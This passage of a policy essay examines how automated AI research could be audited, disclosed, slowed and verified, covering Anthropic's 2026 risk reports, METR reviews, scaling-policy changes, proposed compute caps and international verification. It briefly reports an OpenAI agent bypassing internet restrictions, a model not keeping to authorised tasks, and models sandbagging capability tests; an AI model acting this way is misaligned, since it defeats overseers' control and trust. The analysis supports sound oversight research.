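If 25 per cent of projects have a failure, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. For a large company, the number of audits needed barely depends on the total number of projects, so AI could multiply the amount of research without making this test much more expensive. But if only 5 per cent of projects have a failure, 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance of finding one, and auditors would need about 90 to reach 99 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore also use warning signs, such as missing reviews, to choose some of the projects to audit.

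The main purpose of random audits is to detect a general loss of understanding, and a small number can do that. If a company completed 1,000 projects in a quarter and its staff did not understand 250 of them, 17 random audits would find about four of the 250. But the audits could easily miss the one flaw that made a model dangerous. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a quarter would also contain what is now two and a half years of work, so the company would have to hold audits more often to catch a decline equally early in the research.

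Comprehension audits cannot replace tests of the model, because a team could understand its method perfectly and still be wrong about whether it was safe. The audits also require auditors who know as much as the researchers, and they take up a company's time when its competitors may not hold them. But unlike measures of speed or cost, they give the company a reason to avoid research that its own staff can't explain.

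### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report is a useful test of voluntary disclosure because an outside organisation also read a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

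The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

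The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Someone who read only the public version might have assumed a comfortable margin, and would not have known that Anthropic considered it plausible that there was none.

The difference affects whether Anthropic has reached one of its own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, after reading METR's later assessment, concluded that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic had written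 the threshold, measured its own progress towards it and chosen how to describe the result to the public. METR's access allowed an outside organisation to check the measurement and the description.

The same report also included information that Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to publish. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of conversations at 133 million. A rule that applied only to released products might not have covered this lapse either.

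Mowshowitz had doubted that AI companies' risk reports would be useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He adds that this holds only if the company is not silently leaving out the worst. Evaluators with access to both the public and private versions can check for such omissions, while ordinary readers have to trust the company.

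Outside review can also improve a company's report. After criticising Anthropic's argument about automated research in the February report, METR published an updated review alongside the original. It said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly, although the first version had already come out.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on far more private information than its earlier work. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material was important to METR's conclusions. The public therefore knows that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what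 they concealed.

Earlier METR reviews involved less access and fewer redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the private version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

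| METR's work in 2026 | What it examined | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Risks from agents used inside four companies | None important to its conclusions, except where it says so |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's private risk report | None |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal data, unreleased models and staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

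Four companies and three different subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a clear reason to expect one. The more an evaluator sees of how a company makes its models, the more its findings would interest competitors. Deep access may therefore make the evaluator's conclusions more reliable but reduce the evidence published to support them.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

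The argument has some merit, because describing the most effective methods could speed up research everywhere. But secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped competitors. Mowshowitz particularly regretted that Anthropic had removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Whether research will keep accelerating depends largely on those bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about a question METR itself was unsure of.

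The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade tried to get the missing evidence. On 27 November, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the reasons McCandlish had given. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a case against publishing the report did not justify refusing to show it to the committee in confidence. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

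Byrne is right that confidential disclosure is different from publication. Bank examiners see much that would be valuable to a bank's competitors, and the public never reads most of it. Evidence disclosed confidentially could still leak, and a committee of politicians would struggle to interpret evidence about training methods. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers could plausibly interpret much of what Anthropic removed in more than one way. A technical agency with secure facilities would probably be a better recipient, and could then advise the committee. White wrote in her letter that Anthropic already works with Britain's AI Security Institute on the safety of its models, so a suitable agency may already exist.

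### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving embedded outside evaluators meaningful access. METR's autumn reviews do not show whether this will work. McCandlish said the acceleration assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before the pledge. Jurkovic and colleagues also began their review before Anthropic announced the new terms. They did not have the access those terms describe, but expected different terms for future work. In December, White wrote only that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards its chief executive's proposals.

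Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The voluntary accord has no legal force, so no court could make a company appoint the auditor, show them an unreleased model or publish their findings. The most detailed public evidence about automated research still comes from METR's assessment, which Anthropic arranged before either promise.

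If the embedded evaluators get continuous access, the greatest improvement may be in speed. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July and came out 30 days later. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 3 and Model 4. When the public learned that the July models might have crossed a warning threshold, those models were no longer the company's most advanced.

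An evaluator already inside the company could have raised the question in July, without waiting for a report to be drafted and redacted. But under a voluntary arrangement, the evaluator could raise it only with the company's leaders. If they disagreed, the evaluator could publish what the company allowed or resign, while the research continued.

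## Can automated AI research be slowed or stopped?

An evaluator who can't halt the research can only warn somebody who can, such as the company's leaders or officials acting under a law. Companies' promises to stop usually take the form of an if-then commitment, in which a company says in advance what safety measure it will take if its AI reaches a stated level of capability or risk. It might promise to stop training more capable models once one of its models can do a month's research unaided, and to resume only when its security is good enough to keep foreign spies from stealing the model. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, and it requires little of the company until a model reaches the threshold.

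### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the best-known commitment of this kind, first made in September 2023. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks acceptable. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that it also included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

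Anthropic's reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

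Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a model above its threshold for automated AI research and no competitor is close to having one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost the lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until its own safety was at least as good as theirs.

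Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it has not committed to one. A close race is also the most likely case, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a reader recalled in a reply that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how much Anthropic benefited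 from people acting on promises it later abandoned.

Karnofsky is right about the wording, but the critics have identified a more general problem. An if-then commitment earns a company trust only if people believe the company will keep it when doing so becomes expensive. If the company can rewrite the commitment at that point, outsiders know what it intends to do but have no assurance that it will do it.

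### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of that increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

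Doubling the rate is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by nine. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation.

In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold for dramatic acceleration would not apply if AI made research much faster but other causes slowed it down, keeping the overall pace constant. The company was trying to capture the start of runaway improvement, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Because the definition measures pace rather than human understanding, machines could take over most of the research, and engineers could lose track of it, without the company meeting the threshold.

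*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's assessment changed across three versions of the same passage in the filings for its sale of shares. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, that it had met the threshold.

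The day before that determination, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the research is heading. Relying on expectations also makes sense as a safety rule, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which it redacted from METR's assessment. Zinner also notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

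McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on its pace and on where it stood against its policy. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed this to investors in one paragraph of a long filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, although Anthropic said in the filing that further reports would follow. American law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to bring about this disclosure.

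Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause unless one of its two conditional promises applies. It has planned other measures for this point:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- systematic checks of its models' alignment;
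- internal tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- published findings from all of this, with a review by an independent expert.

These measures would let overseers see more, but none limits the speed of the research. The November filing goes a little further. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

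### Brakes a government could apply

A government could slow every AI company in its country at once, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasts of rapid AI progress, proposes several ways the United States could do this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's larger plan, which would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) until 2040.

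The simplest way to slow automated AI research is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. This needs little preparation, but companies could generate training data in advance, and their engineers could still look for ways to run models more efficiently.

Capping the compute used for AI research would be less drastic than stopping the research. AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, but companies would have to publish the safety research, and a company has little reason to pay for a discovery that it must share with competitors. Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers'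 data or buy data generated by other companies' AI. Otherwise, they could get their customers to do some of the forbidden work.

Cotra's formula, in which algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experimental compute, gives a rough estimate of the effect. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute, for an effective total of 10 per cent. For a company that had been using half its compute for capabilities research, the cap would then be a fivefold cut. If people do all the research labour, the pace of progress falls to 1/√5, or 45 per cent, of its former rate. If AI does all of it on the same restricted compute, labour also falls fivefold and the pace drops to 20 per cent. The cap would therefore become more effective as research was automated. But if the company's total compute tripled every year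 and the cap stayed at a fixed percentage, research compute would return to its original level in about 18 months.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes combining a hard cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and the tax is for social harms that grow more gradually and that people need time to adapt to.

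A compulsory delay would restrict the AI models doing research instead of their compute. Under AI Futures Project's version, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would impose the minimum generation time that Ord considers so important, so at most four generations could build on each other in three years, however capable the models were. The public could also use a model before the company's own researchers did, the reverse of present practice.

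The delay would have little effect while progress was slow but a large effect if it sped up. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a nine-month-old model is two doublings out of date. At ten times that pace, it would be 20 doublings out of date, a roughly millionfold difference in efficiency. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate much should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies could keep improving the software around an old model without restarting the nine-month wait.

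Ord and Chan et al. also mention directly limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be before they train it, so the limit would need a rule for models that exceed it. If the limit were one point a month on a capability index, and a new model scored five points more than the last, the company might have to wait five months before using it. A company could try to avoid the wait by training the model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and having AI search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

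IFP would make restrictions of this kind conditional. The government would first specify which automated research activities posed severe risks, and at what level. Only companies that passed that level would face incentives to move compute and staff from those activities into new uses for existing AI or into making further automation safer. This would avoid slowing harmless work, but the government would have to choose the level correctly in advance.

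### Evidence of safety before training continues

Speed is only a rough guide to danger. A company might make fast progress safely with a well-understood method, or make a dangerous model slowly. Instead of limiting speed, governments could require a company to show that its next step is safe. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and the proposals Amodei made in November 2026 both take this approach. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable.

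The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes a numerical limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. It could do so by slowing down, monitoring its systems better, or choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people could follow.

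The project derives the 1 per cent from deliberately rough assumptions. Without restrictions, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of a takeover. The rules would reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total is

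1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 per cent.

A monthly limit allows more total risk the longer the process takes. If the rules slowed the companies so that the same progress took 30 months, the total would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60 per cent. Keeping it to 40 per cent would require a monthly limit of about 0.6 per cent. A limit on the risk of the whole transition would avoid this problem, though assessors would find that risk even harder to estimate.

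A permitted risk of 40 per cent would be extraordinary in any other industry. American aviation regulators allow about a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. AI Futures Project acknowledges the comparison, and says that even 1 per cent a month might be very hard to achieve while AI was changing so fast. Assessors also have no established method for estimating such a risk, and the project expects companies to pressure them. It warns that a badly run version of the scheme could displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate.

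### Prohibitions and red lines

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio. A ban would avoid the need to work out a safe speed for development. But a developer might not know in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence. An enforceable ban would therefore have to stop some earlier activity, such as very large training runs or particular kinds of research.

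Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, agreed on an earlier stopping point in Beijing in 2024. Under their red line, an AI system could copy or improve itself only if people had expressly approved the step and helped to carry it out. Improvement included creating new systems at least as capable as the original, so a company couldn't escape the rule by calling the improved model a successor.

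The requirement for human assistance matters because, with approval alone, a manager could sign a form and let AI do everything else. But the red line does not specify how much assistance is enough. People still direct most of the research at Anthropic, so the company could double its pace, as METR estimates it has, without crossing the line. A rule against AI improving itself without people is meant to prevent a loss of human control, and would do little to stop research that people nominally direct from becoming too fast for them to follow.

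For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked them about red lines. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues report that 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, while Bodkin and colleagues report 14 from the same interviews. Yet the researchers were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency.

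Their main objection was that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the danger. "No AI may start an intelligence explosion" describes the danger well, but inspectors could not test for it. They could easily test whether a model scored above 80 per cent on a set of research tasks. But a harmless model might exceed that score, and a company might start an explosion with many copies of a model that scored below it. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own threshold, which suggests that the problem is real.

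A precise line can still be useful. A speed limit is a poor measure of dangerous driving, but drivers know what it requires and can't easily dispute a camera's reading. A former researcher at a frontier developer called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines are easiest to defend where crossing one by mistake would do serious harm and a false alarm would not.

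Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One called verifying compliance "a nightmare", and some thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. Even optimising a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, might count as self-improvement. Participants also worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would do nothing. As a partial answer to this timing problem, staff at AI Futures Project all favour trying out mild restrictions now so that stronger ones would work when needed. They disagree about whether strong restrictions would already be worthwhile, and their median dates for AI that can automate all coding range from 2027 to 2030.

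Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. One wanted compulsory reporting so that officials could make informed decisions as AI developed. This is a good reason to begin with reporting, but officials who receive an alarming report still need some way to slow the research.

The study describes the researchers' reasons better than it measures how common their views are. About one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and some participants recommended others. The interviews also took place before the incidents and accelerated progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

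### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In August, it announced that it had paused some reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept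 to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes pausing impossible. OpenAI stopped valuable work while its rivals continued. But it did so after failures it could not ignore, and it decided for itself when conditions were good enough to resume. Accelerating research might not produce such a failure until very late. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company's own researchers from using the model.

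More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter quoted by AI Futures Project. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the employees did not ask for one to begin. Their request suggests that many of those closest to the work do not think their employers can manage its pace alone.

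On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown and proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. This support did not by itself slow the companies down, since the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic was for October, a month later.

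Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

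If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-week delay gives up about three months of progress at the old rate, which is a real sacrifice when competitors are only months behind. But it delays only one training run, and a company can use its existing models to prepare while it waits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and so encourages others to race too. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

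Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that how developers build AI matters as well as whether they build it, because their methods can greatly change the size of the risks. That defence is strongest if careful work can make the risks small, which Amodei believes and Mowshowitz doubts. Amodei relies on legislation as well as Anthropic's example. His proposals include legal limits on recursive self-improvement and on the pace of AI development, which would also bind careless competitors. Anthropic dropped its pledge because it decided that it could not safely stop alone, and asking governments to make everyone slow down is consistent with that reason.

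### What slowing down could cost

Slower research would delay AI's benefits along with its dangers. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, so slowing research could mean that people die waiting for treatments. Most of the proposed limits would leave existing models on sale, and a requirement to use compute to serve customers could even make those models cheaper. But the limits would still delay any benefits that depend on better models.

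This disagreement depends on how large the risk of human extinction is and how much a delay would reduce it. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. By this calculation, which leaves out future generations, people who think the risk is far higher than that and that a year of safety work would reduce it enough should accept the delay. Those who put the whole risk below 0.75 per cent, or who expect the year to be wasted, should reject it.

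Rivals could also catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. By this argument, a pause would slow both countries, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. It might even come out further ahead if it used the time to protect its models from theft. However, a government might notice too late that the lead had gone, and by the project's own estimates, a purely American slowdown could last about a year at most.

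Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a ban on using AI in AI research could make progress on safety much harder or even impossible, because every frontier developer plans to use increasingly capable models to monitor other AI systems, improve security and study how models work. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents reduced known faults in smaller models, supports his argument. But a nine-month delay would still let companies use older models for safety work, and AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research and monitoring if inspectors can keep the exemptions from becoming loopholes. It also prefers to save most of the slowdown for later, when AI is more dangerous but also more helpful to safety researchers.

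Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse these powers to help a favoured company. AI Futures Project considers this a particular danger with limits based on estimated risk, because nobody could prove that an assessor had been biased. With a limit on compute, anyone who inspected the records could see whether a company had broken it. Limiting every company to the same percentage of its compute could still preserve the leader's advantage, because five per cent of the largest company's compute may be more than a small competitor has in total. An absolute limit would avoid that, but it would take much more from large companies.

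Ball argues more broadly that fear of recursive self-improvement leads people to treat every use of AI in AI research as dangerous. He compares this to environmentalists who began by opposing carbon emissions and came to oppose energy use in general. Better AI will help people design chemicals, for example, which could mean new materials as well as new weapons. He does not think the dangers justify a ban on using AI to improve AI, but he does want laws to keep people in practical control. For the largest companies, he supports embedded evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong security, and audits of whether they follow their own safety practices.

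*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes similar recommendations for companies where AI agents have largely automated or accelerated research. These companies should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and should detect agents that misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. They should also have strong information security and quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks.

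Ball is right that a total ban would stop much useful and fairly safe work, but few of the proposals are total bans. A nine-month delay, for example, would let a model do AI research once it was old enough. His own measures would give outsiders a much better view of the research, but a company could comply with all of them and still double its pace again. His demand that people keep practical control also needs a definition that inspectors can apply. They would have to decide whether a person who approves a hundred machine-designed experiments a day controls them, and a precise answer would face the same difficulty as a precise red line.

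## Could rival states agree on limits and check compliance?

Even if inspectors had a workable definition of human control, they could apply it only where their government has authority. A country that slowed its companies might let a less careful country overtake it. Chan and colleagues add that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives rivals a reason to attack, or threaten to, before that happens.

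### How much time a limit on today's leaders would buy

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

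Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer another way to estimate the delay. Once such a model matches the leading models, limits on those models no longer keep that level of capability from anyone. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. A little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. This single case was unusually quick, so four months is better treated as a low estimate of the delay than as an average.

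If followers are ℓ months behind and advance at v times the leaders' former pace, they take ℓ/v months to reach the point where the leaders stopped. The followers would probably slow down once the leaders stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up, which implies that v is between a third and two-thirds. At those speeds, followers with a four-month lag would catch up in six to twelve months.

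If a limit applied only to today's leading AI companies, others would reach today's frontier in between four months and a year, or perhaps two years if the limit covered every company in both countries. Nobody knows how much further they would have to go to build something that people could not control, so the same pause could be much more useful if it began early.

### The race as a game between two countries

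*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models the choice facing two governments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B.

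A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the winner gets a payoff of 10 and the loser gets 2. A country that races alone always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. Building AGI in a race lowers both countries' payoffs by 3 because it might cause a disaster. If both hold back, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2.

| Payoffs to countries X and Y | Y holds back | Y races |
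|---|---|---|
| X holds back | 6 and 6 | −1 and 7 |
| X races | 7 and −1 | 3 and 3 |

X and Y each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 3, although both would have got 6 by holding back.

More fear of the technology changes this. If D is 5, a country that races alone gets only 5, so it has no reason to break a truce. But if the other country races, it still does better by racing too, because it gets 1 instead of −3. Both countries could then end up holding back or both could race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that when the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still race.

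If both governments instead believe the winner would lose control of its AI, any race ends with −10 for each, and neither can gain by racing. But a government that thinks it could keep control still faces the payoffs in the original table, and the other government cannot count on its restraint.

Verification can help even when beliefs stay the same. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of detecting a secret race early enough for the other country to join in. With D at 3, a cheat gets 3 if caught and 7 if not, or 7 − 4q on average. Cheating is then worse than the 6 from mutual restraint if q is above 25 per cent. In general, q must be greater than

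1 − 2D/(A − B).

The less a government fears the technology, the better the verification has to be. If D is only 1, inspectors need a 75 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If D is zero, detection alone is never enough, and cheating would have to carry a further penalty, such as sanctions. Real governments also don't know these values, and a third country could break a truce between the other two.

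### How inspectors could check compliance

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared uses of AI chips are what it claims and that it has no undeclared uses, such as a hidden data centre. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, so a country that evaded one might still be caught by another.

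| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but needs development |
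| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing a data centre did | Can be added to existing chips, but needs development and a trusted place to analyse the results |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, but people may lie successfully |
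| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | In use already, but hard for third parties to confirm |

Verification would combine the sensors with repeated calculations. Suppose a country declares that a data centre spent March training a model. It gives the code, data and saved versions of the model to a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that the results match the saved versions. If 1 per cent of the stretches were false, repeating 300 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The power readings then show whether the declared training accounts for all the computing that took place.

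None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, so they also have to count chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the few factories that can make them, and looking for existing chips through company reports, electricity use, intelligence gathering and surprise inspections. They expect existing chips to cause more distrust, since each side would suspect the other of hiding some.

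Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical difficulty they identified, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices. Until they do, an agreement would depend mostly on informers, interviews, spies and on-site inspectors at data centres. Verification could also leak trade secrets or concentrate power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring device that could also switch chips off.

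### Why research is harder to see than a training run

All six layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months. A large training run does, but much of the software research behind a possible intelligence explosion does not, because an experiment may need only a few chips for an afternoon. AI agents that do research also run on the same chips as ordinary services. From outside the data centre, a model writing training code for an employee looks much like one writing a web page for a customer.

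Diverting a small share of computing power could therefore support a large secret project. If OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, one per cent of its computing power could run 200,000, and a power meter with a 2 per cent error would not reveal the diversion. The secret project would have little compute for experiments, but far more researchers than any AI company employs.

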